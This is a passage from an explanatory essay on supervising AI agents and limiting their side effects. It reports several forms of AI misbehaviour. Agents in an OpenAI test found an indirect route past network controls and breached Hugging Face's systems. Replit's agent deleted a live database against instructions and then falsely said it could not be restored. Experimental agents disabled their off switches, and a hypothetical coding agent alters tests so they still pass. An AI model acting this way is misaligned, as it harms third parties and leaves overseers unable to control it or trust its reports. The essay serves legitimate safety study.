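| 100 agents | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 700 agents | 26 seconds | 30 minutes |

A team that needs five and a half hours to respond can stop the person in time, but not even a single agent. In the last column, adding agents soon saves little time, because the sequential steps alone take half an hour. Speeding up the agents has no such limit, since doubling their speed halves all their times in the table.

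Real agents share work less neatly than this. METR found that they did not always coordinate well and sometimes got into conflicts, and it couldn't tell how much their cooperation had helped them. But they organised themselves quickly, and within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages.

Large numbers of agents also make it harder to understand what happened. METR worked with about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them several million tokens (fragments of words) long. If each record contained only 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

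### Supervising a much faster organisation

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks AI's speed will eventually make human control impossible. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argues that trying to control such a system would put people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that they would lose whatever constraints they had first placed on it.

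The part of this argument about speed holds even without a conflict. If a director's staff all want to carry out her wishes but work 100 times as fast as she does, her eight-hour day is 800 working hours for them, or 20 working weeks. A report on the company that takes her a day to read is nearly five months out of date when she finishes.

The staff can wait for her or go ahead without her. Suppose each team needs a decision after 40 hours of its own work, which is 24 minutes for her, and she takes 10 minutes to make it. A single team would spend about 29% of its time waiting. With ten teams, she could answer each one only once every 100 minutes, so each would be idle 76% of the time. If they go ahead without her, they have to guess what she wants, and meaning well doesn't help much when she has never considered the question. She may still set the general direction, but her staff will make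 most of the decisions.

The agents in July had begun to form an organisation of this kind, without a human director. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with this agent.

The argument is convincing for a director who wants to approve each decision, but less so for supervision in general. Directors of large companies can't follow most of what their staff do either, so they rely on budgets, fixed rules and auditors, which have rough equivalents for AI agents.

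### Slower agents, automatic limits and AI monitors

The operator decides how many agents to run, how fast and for how long. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and let some reason far more than its products allow. It found that the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the message board. Shorter tests with fewer agents would have given staff more time to respond and agents fewer chances to cooperate, but would have revealed less about the models' maximum abilities.

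The operator still has this choice as long as the agents run on its own computers. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. OpenAI could have reduced the activity earlier by ending the runs itself. Competition makes it harder to rely on operators to do this, as it did with permission prompts.

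Automatic limits, like the circuit breakers in financial markets, don't require anyone to understand what is happening. A rule that ended any isolated test as soon as its agents reached the internet would have stopped this one at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, more than three days before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face's systems. But the rule would have worked only if it detected the connection, and the agents had found an indirect route that OpenAI's controls failed to block.

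A limit can also remain fast enough as agents get faster. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because there may still be enough margin. A limit that acts within a second is fast enough for every row of the table above, including the one with 700 agents.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff seem to have needed a reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule would have had them pause it even if they didn't yet understand the alert. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

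OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity, so even under the new rule, the notification and the decision together could take an hour. In the invented example, an hour is soon enough to stop one agent but slightly too late to stop ten.

AI systems can do some of the supervising. Hugging Face first noticed the attack through AI-assisted monitoring, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it had to switch to an open model on its own computers.

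OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which examines models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent also flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. OpenAI had not been using that reviewer on ExploitGym. Both results concern an attack the company had already studied, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for either, so they are weak evidence that these systems would catch the next incident.

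METR's experience shows that such systems are still far from replacing human investigators. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the agents' records. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis.

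These weaknesses matter less for raising an alarm than for explaining a week of events. A monitor that often misjudges an agent's motives could still detect that the agent is using someone else's password. For now, AI monitors are probably best used to trigger a pause quickly, so that people can take as long as they need to work out what happened.

### What the shutdown cost

After 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and initially cut off outside network access for all work in that research environment. By 23 July, it had shut down nearly all work with the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and models derived from it. OpenAI is restarting work case by case under tighter restrictions.

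The shutdown had little effect on customers, because OpenAI's products stayed available and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. It did set back research, but OpenAI's report gives no figure for how much. Some of the lost work was safety work, since tests like ExploitGym show, before release, how dangerous a model could be. The shutdown also made the incident harder to study. METR could read the main model's records but couldn't run new experiments on it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

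An earlier, smaller pause would almost certainly have lost less research time, but a rule that pauses work early will also pause a lot of harmless work. To use invented numbers, if each experiment loses two hours a week to a false alarm, it loses about 1.2% of its running time, or a little over four days a year. If a serious incident leads to a four-week shutdown, the rule saves at least as much research time as it loses by preventing one shutdown every six years.

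With a false alarm every day, the loss rises to about 8%, or 30 days a year. To make up for this, the rule would have to prevent slightly more than one four-week shutdown every year. Staff who receive that many false alarms might also start dismissing them, much as programmers approve permission prompts without reading them.

These sums include only the research time OpenAI would lose, not the harm to Hugging Face, so they understate the value of an early pause.

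## Penalising irreversible actions and undoing the rest

If nobody predicts or stops a harmful action in time, people can still avoid lasting harm if they can reverse its effects. Some researchers train agents to avoid irreversible changes. Others build software that can undo an agent's actions.

Whether a change is reversible depends partly on who is available to reverse it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts a robot's mark on a wall as reversible because the robot's owner can repaint the wall, even if the robot cannot.

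### The box in the corner

The usual test case comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent must reach a goal, but a box blocks the direct route. The agent can push the box but not pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move.

| Route | Score the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
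| Push the box down into a corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take two extra moves and push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

The hidden score subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, because the agent can't get it out again. An agent given only the visible score gains 2 points by taking the route that leaves the box in a corner, though that route is 8 points worse on the hidden score. The designer could add a rule about boxes in corners, but a robot in a real factory would need a similar rule for every other change that people would mind.

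### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a general penalty that doesn't mention boxes. At each step, the agent receives

r − β·d

where *r* is the task reward, *d* measures how much the agent has disrupted its surroundings, and β sets how much that matters. Their measure of disruption, relative reachability, is

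d = (1/N) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states of the world. R(x; s) is how easily the agent could get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 if it never could to 1 if it certainly could. The baseline is a state used for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is therefore the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent could reach each state.

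A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, but it fails in the box example. An agent that has pushed the box to the right can push it back, but then stands on the wrong side of it and can't recreate the original arrangement. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. For the same reason, breaking a hundred vases incurs no greater penalty than breaking one.

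Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid has 100 possible states. Pushing the box to the right makes 10 of them unreachable, and pushing it into the corner makes 70 unreachable. If the agent receives the penalty once, at the end, the safe route is worth 43 − 0.1β and the corner route 45 − 0.7β. The agent takes the safe route once β exceeds about 3.3. If standing still is worth 0, the agent stops doing the task once β exceeds 430.

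The gap between 3.3 and 430 leaves a designer plenty of room for error, but only because the safe route is nearly as good as the dangerous one. Some tasks require an irreversible step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty allows this if the reward for the omelette is large enough, whereas a ban on irreversible actions would not.

In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability led the agent to take the safe route, while the simpler penalty did not. However, they chose each value of β by trying eight and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A designer who doesn't know which side effects matter has no such score to use. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

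### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers often correct an agent's faulty goal after seeing how the agent behaves. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken a machine it needs for the corrected goal. Breaking the machine would also interfere with many other goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of unrelated goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that one down yet.

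Attainable utility preservation (AUP) turns this into a penalty on each action *a* in state *s*:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for extra goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The top sum measures how much the action changes these totals, compared with doing nothing for one step. The bottom sum puts the change on a common scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

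Take three extra goals with invented values.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total change | Divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box to the right | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Push the box into the corner | 2 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 |

Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 by default. At that value, the penalty is 0.03 for the push to the right and 0.37 for the push into the corner, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in the box environment. This supports the idea that the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve.

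In these tests, the agent never finishes if the penalty's strength, λ, is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of its extra goals, so finishing incurs a penalty of λ and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. A designer can start with a λ so high that the agent is overcautious and useless, then lower it until the agent begins to work. This is safer than starting with a reckless agent.

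AUP penalises increases as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue its extra goals. Penalising increases matters when the agent faces shutdown, because disabling its off switch would let it pursue those goals for longer, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, some agents penalised only for losses did disable the switch. But penalising increases can also discourage an agent from making useful improvements.

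### How a bad baseline backfires

Every such penalty needs a baseline to compare the agent's actions with. The most obvious one is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues designed a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to cross the room. If it is penalised for any departure from the starting state, it takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

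Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this problem but creates another. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a disruption for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

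| Test | Score with no penalty | Score with a badly chosen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 (starting state) |
| Vase | 0.98 | 0 (agent never acts) |

A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Both penalties were meant to make the agent safer, but it did much worse with either one than with no penalty.

The usual solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, as AUP does. The agent is then penalised only once for removing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. But a comparison over a single step can miss delayed effects. In one test by Turner and colleagues, an agent would shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it at once appeared to change very little. The penalty was 1 when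 it should have been 250, and an agent using the simplest version of AUP disabled the switch. Simulating what would follow each choice fixes this, but again requires a good forecast.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous, which can make it a poor baseline for measuring side effects. An agent driving on a winding road would get no added penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because letting go of the wheel would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that the agent might even let go of the wheel, because that counts as the least disruptive choice. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define the equivalent for each new task.

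### Side effects and task reward in SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live, die and spread. The agent builds patterns in marked areas or removes unwanted red cells. There are fragile green patterns nearby, and the agent gets no reward for leaving them intact. Side effects are much harder to foresee than in the box example because disturbing one cell can set off a chain of changes.

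Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows how much of the task the agents completed on boards where nothing changed by itself, and how much of the possible damage to green patterns they caused.

| Penalty strength | Building: task done | Building: damage | Removing: task done | Removing: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
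| 0 | 48% | 35% | 76% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 33% | 70% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21% | 70% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 13% | 49% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 27% | 13% | 53% | 10% |

A penalty of 1.0 looks like a reasonable trade-off in the building task. It reduced damage by 40% and the work done by about an eighth, although the agents took about 55% more steps. Raising the penalty to 1.5 reduced damage and work by a further 38% each, so the further drop in damage came only from doing less. In the removal task, damage kept falling faster than the work done, but at the highest penalty settings the agents needed about eight times as many steps as with no penalty.

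The same penalty failed on boards where yellow cells appeared at random. In the removal task, a penalty strength of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new cells to keep the board as it had been at the start, as in the sushi problem but on a larger scale. When agents only had to find an exit, a penalty strength of 0.1 reduced their success from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage.

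AUP did much better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave each agent one extra goal, produced by a network that compressed images of the board into a single number. They compared these agents with one trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
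| Removing | About the same | About 75% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with random growth | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have increased reward by helping the agents learn. If so, better agents might not get the same benefit, since these were far from perfect and a perfect player couldn't gain anything from an extra penalty. The agents also played levels they had trained on. In a separate test, side effects tended to rise with the number of different levels, though they stayed below those of agents without a penalty. At five times the default penalty strength, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

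AUP changes an agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned the penalty, so the agent can still cause irreversible damage while it is learning. The lava test described earlier showed the same weakness.

### Slack as an agreed price

The strengths λ and β are awkward for an operator to set, because neither shows in advance how much task performance will be lost. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) instead uses slack, written δ, which is the most task performance the operator agrees to give up for fewer side effects. If the best possible plan has value V*, the agent picks the least damaging plan worth at least V* − δ.

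They also show how to find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects:

1. Find the best plan with every action allowed.
2. Forbid every action that causes a side effect, and find the best remaining plan.
3. Subtract the value of the second plan from that of the first.

In one of their tests, a car splashes pedestrians if it drives through puddles at high speed. Crossing a square has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. On an invented route of 20 squares, 3 of them with puddles, the fastest trip has a cost of 20. Slowing down for the puddles raises it to 23, which requires a slack of 3, or 15% of the original cost. In their tests, the required slack was within 15% of the task's expected cost in most cases where the agent could avoid side effects.

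If no acceptable plan remains after step 2, the required slack is infinite and the operator has to choose a limit. A person might accept a robot that takes 15% longer to keep a box off the rug, but not one that takes ten times as long. Slack guarantees that person a level of usefulness but doesn't limit harm, since the agent may dirty the rug whenever a clean route would exceed the limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore say that the method is unsuitable where side effects threaten safety. In those cases, it would make more sense to cap the harm and accept the resulting loss of performance.

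The agent must also learn which actions cause side effects, and in these tests it did so by asking a simulated human as many as 7,000 questions. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) later found that an agent learned less well when its description of the world left out a relevant feature, such as the type of floor. They also suggest that a person could change the surroundings instead of changing the agent. Rolling up the rug takes a minute, has to be done only once, and may not reduce the robot's performance.

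### Language-model agents

Language-model agents cause side effects of this kind even on ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed something it had no authority to change. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a test that measured only success would have missed most of the problem. Ambiguous requests were the kind of trap that led to violations most often, in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds.

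These violations are not all irreversible, but ambiguity matters because an agent can't learn from any impact penalty which of two people called Anna should receive an email, so it would have to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small agents on examples of what not to do, and none learned to ask when a request left the contact unclear. The paper also describes POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks an agent's tool calls if their effects are hard to reverse. Blocking calls doesn't require retraining the model, but it stops useful irreversible actions along with harmful ones.

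*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language-model agents on the box problem. The agents receive a description of the grid that mentions neither safety nor the hidden score, and must learn from experience which moves are dangerous. The paper also adapts the problem to a database migration. Agents that learn this way still need someone or something to signal danger, and with a real database the first signal might come after data has been lost.

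*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to allow scoring functions other than Q values, which nobody could calculate exactly for an office computer. Its method also adjusts λ while the agent works, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The operator therefore sets how much harm to tolerate, whereas with slack the operator sets how much loss of performance to tolerate. Limiting the long-run rate is sensible for misplaced files but less reassuring for disasters, since a rate of 1% over 10,000 actions permits about 100 of them.

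### Ways to undo an agent's actions

An agent can be less cautious if its actions can be undone. In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed GoEx, a system that runs language-model agents and lets a person check the results of an action afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. GoEx reverses unwanted actions when it can, and otherwise limits the possible damage by restricting what the agent can access.

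Software offers several ways to reverse an action or postpone its effect.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save a copy, and restore it if something goes wrong | Loses good changes made since the copy |
| Staged commit | Make changes in a private area, and publish them together after a check | Other people can't use the work until then |
| Delayed sending | Hold a message or payment for a set time | Helps only if someone notices the mistake in time |
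| Compensating action | Take a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund | May cost money, fail or need another party's consent |

Taking snapshots more often reduces the first weakness. If a shop takes 1,200 orders an hour and copies its database hourly, restoring the latest copy loses 600 orders on average. Copying every five minutes reduces that to 50 but uses more storage and computing.

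Compensating actions are more complicated because actions depend on one another. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of everything an agent has done. Suppose the agent books a flight, then a taxi to meet it, and then fails to book a hotel. The system responds in stages:

1. If the failure looks temporary, it tries the hotel again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks the language model for an alternative, such as another hotel.
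3. If no alternative works, it looks up the action that reverses each earlier booking.
4. It cancels the taxi before the flight, because the taxi depended on the flight.
5. It reports the result to the agent, which can make a new plan.

A cancellation may fail, and then the system can only report an error. Even if it succeeds, the user may owe a fee.

### Recovery rates and overhead

Undoing changes inside a computer can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) stages an agent's effects and discards them if something goes wrong. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, and rollback made up only 2.9% of recovery time. The failed step and checking that the task could continue took most of the rest. Cordon also reduced the text the language model had to process by about 24% to 28%, because it ended bad runs early. It was slower mainly on tasks with many deletions to stage and reverse.

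Recovery is harder when the agent doesn't know whether an action took effect. For example, a payment may go through but the confirmation may get lost. If the agent retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the first payment still stands. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents that simply retried duplicated an effect in 512 of 960 trials.

A common remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so that the receiving server can recognise a repeat. With labels, successful recovery rose from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. Across all tasks it rose only from 43% to 53%, which could be due to chance. The overall gain was small because only three of the services in the test recognised the labels, so an agent's developer can't fix this problem alone.

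*Atomix* (2026) combines retries, compensation and checks for duplicates. When 30% of tool calls failed in a set of online shopping tasks, it completed 57% of tasks without leaving anything duplicated or half finished. Six alternatives, some of them partial versions of Atomix, scored 0% to 7%. That gap is too large to be mostly luck, even with only 30 tasks per setting. Atomix still didn't complete 43% of tasks cleanly, although tool calls failed far more often in this test than most services would tolerate.

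Commercial tools have adopted little of this. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 38 agent systems in practical use and 12 research systems. None of the 38 could compensate for effects an agent had already caused outside its own environment, while three of the research systems had tested such compensation. Nearly all of the 38 offered sandboxes and human approval, and otherwise relied on restoring local files.

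### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held real records. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it restored the data.

Three of the four conditions for lasting harm were met. The agent acted against its instructions, Lemkin didn't foresee the deletion, and he had no time to stop it. The data survived because the agent's command didn't destroy Replit's means of restoring it. Replit later said it would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent could experiment without affecting live records.

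The agent's false statement about recovery was a separate danger. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten data he could have restored. An agent's claims about what people can undo are unreliable, so recovery instructions should come from the platform.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. Suppose a mistaken command erases a live database once in 1,000 days, and an unrelated fault makes the backup unusable 1% of the time. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 100,000 per day. If the same password controls both, and half of these commands also erase the backup, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000. Keeping the backup under a separate account costs very little compared with losing both, and the agent loses no useful ability.

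### What undo cannot reach

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that compensation works only if someone has written a suitable reversing action and can reconstruct the earlier state. Some effects meet neither condition, such as decisions people made on advice from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it.

| Effect | What people can still do | What remains |
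|---|---|---|
| Someone has read a message | Send a correction or an apology | The reader knows what it said |
| A password has leaked | Replace it | Anything an intruder has already copied |
| Another company has spent money because of a false order | Pay compensation, if it agrees on an amount | Its lost time and materials |
| A person has been hurt | Provide treatment | Permanent injury or death |

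Delaying an action leaves time to prevent some of these effects. An agent that holds outgoing email for ten minutes can still cancel a message during that time, provided a person or a program checks it. The delay hardly matters for a monthly newsletter, but it would ruin a live conversation with a customer. A surgical robot's cut is irreversible once it begins, however long the robot waits beforehand.

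Once most harmful actions can be undone, the irreversible ones account for most of the remaining harm. In the earlier model, suppose a harmful action loses 5,000 if it is irreversible and 50 if it can be undone. If undo works for 95% of harmful actions, the average loss falls from 5,000 to about 298, of which the other 5% account for 250. Reducing the loss from each reversible action from 50 to 5 would save less than 43 per harmful action on average, while preventing half of the irreversible ones would save 125. Human approval is therefore most valuable for messages, payments and physical actions, although waiting also tends to reduce usefulness most for these actions.

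## Two mathematical models of limited optimisation

Even if people can undo most of an agent's actions, the agent may still pursue a wrong goal as hard as it can. An operator could instead limit how hard it pursues the goal. Two mathematical models suggest that this need not make the agent less useful, because pursuing an imperfect goal less hard can produce more of what people want.

### When a goal leaves something out

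*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes that people care about. People want more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J < L of the attributes, and gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as high as possible.

Take a video site whose owner cares about advertising revenue, A, and the well-being of its community, W. The two share resources, so A + W can be at most 6. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner's true utility is

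U = 65 − 2^(6 − A) − 2^(6 − W)

Each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The objective includes only revenue, so the robot keeps moving resources from well-being to revenue.

| Revenue (A) | Well-being (W) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 31 |
| 3 | 3 | 49 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | −191 |
| 10 | −4 | −959 |

Revenue rises in every row, so an owner who watched only revenue would see steady progress.

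Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete objective eventually leads to such a loss if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute that the objective doesn't name can fall low enough.

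The final result gets worse without limit as the lowest level that attribute can reach falls. This happens whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the robot uses.

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. The first condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources. The video site meets all three requirements.

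The second condition is easier for an operator to change. If a law kept W from falling below 3, the same robot with the same faulty goal would stop at a utility of 49, the best possible result. With a lower limit of −4, it would end at a utility of −959.

### Fixing what the goal omits, or revising the goal

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything that its objective doesn't name. If the objective also values the named attributes as people do, any improvement in the objective makes people better off. Penalising side effects is a less strict way to achieve the same aim.

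On the video site, this remedy would leave the owner with no gain instead of 49, because every resource is already in use and revenue can't rise unless well-being falls. If two units of resources were idle, revenue could rise to 2 and utility to 48. The remedy therefore sacrifices little value when resources are idle but much more when improvement requires a trade-off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it would be hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

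Their other remedy lets a person revise the objective at regular intervals. At each review she looks at what has happened so far, then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. The robot pursues its current objective until the next review.

Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of well-being to gain a tiny amount of revenue before the first review. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately, which yields no benefit.

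The model therefore also needs the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it may take resources from well-being but spends all of them on revenue. If the objective includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, any gain on the proxy also increases true utility within some region around the current state, but may reduce it outside that region.

The robot must stay in the region until the next review, so its top speed multiplied by the time between reviews has to be small enough. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to the paper, turns this into a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react.

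Suppose the robot on the video site moves one unit of resources a day. If its owner reviews it after three days, utility is at its peak of 49 and she can stop the robot there. After six days she has gained nothing, and after ten days utility is −959. A robot ten times as fast reaches the peak in about 7 hours and −959 in a day. Its goal is no worse than the slow robot's, but a daily review now comes too late. With the slow robot, the owner waits less than three days longer and still gets the whole benefit.

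The model makes two assumptions that ease the owner's job. The first is that at each review she knows which attributes matter most, including those her objective leaves out. The model therefore suits someone who knows what she wants but can't fit it all into one objective, and helps much less if she hasn't thought of well-being at all. The second is that every change can be undone. At −959, she could name well-being in the next objective and the robot would move the resources back, whereas a real community might never recover. Where effects are irreversible, the robot would have to be slower than the model suggests, or the reviews more frequent.

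Neither remedy alone guarantees maximum utility, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the two together do if the objective names the most and least sensitive attributes at each review and the robot leaves all others fixed. The worked example below uses their recommendation system, which has four attributes, with invented starting values. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

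| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Robot pursues only revenue and quality to the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| With both remedies: after naming revenue and well-being | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| With both remedies: after then naming quality and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The last row shows the best total available, and the robot reached it with objectives that never included more than two of the four attributes.

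### Why random behaviour can be safer than competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy assume the objective can be wrong in any way, not only by leaving things out. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

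The true reward scores every outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Three quantities determine whether the result counts as a catastrophe.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Contemporary value, V₀ | The best average true reward from a plan chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes |
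| Primordial value, V̄ | The best average true reward from perfectly pursuing a goal chosen with no such information |
| Safety threshold, V† | A level between the two, below which performance is catastrophic |

The example of a humanoid robot shows why V₀ should be higher than V̄. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random falls over, which is useless but leaves the world as valuable as before. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and most possible arrangements are worth almost nothing to people.

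Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that acted at random would probably never get a code change accepted. A superintelligent agent might be rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

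The utility company could easily prevent this failure by denying the agent access to the thresholds and the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

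information in bits ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. *D* measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome:

D = V†·log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†)·log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))

In this formula, *q* is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated goal. Dividing by *p* makes the requirement much larger, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to identify many safe alternatives.

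With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so at 10 seconds a choice, collecting the information would take about 5,500 years of full-time work.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. This seems too high, or at least needs more support. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe that outcome in full. Making *q* a thousand times smaller raises *D* only from about 4 to about 9, so *D* reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

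The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other, and that whether an outcome is possible is unrelated to whether it is good. Real preferences follow patterns, so someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in another is bad too. An extended version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

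### The right amount of capability

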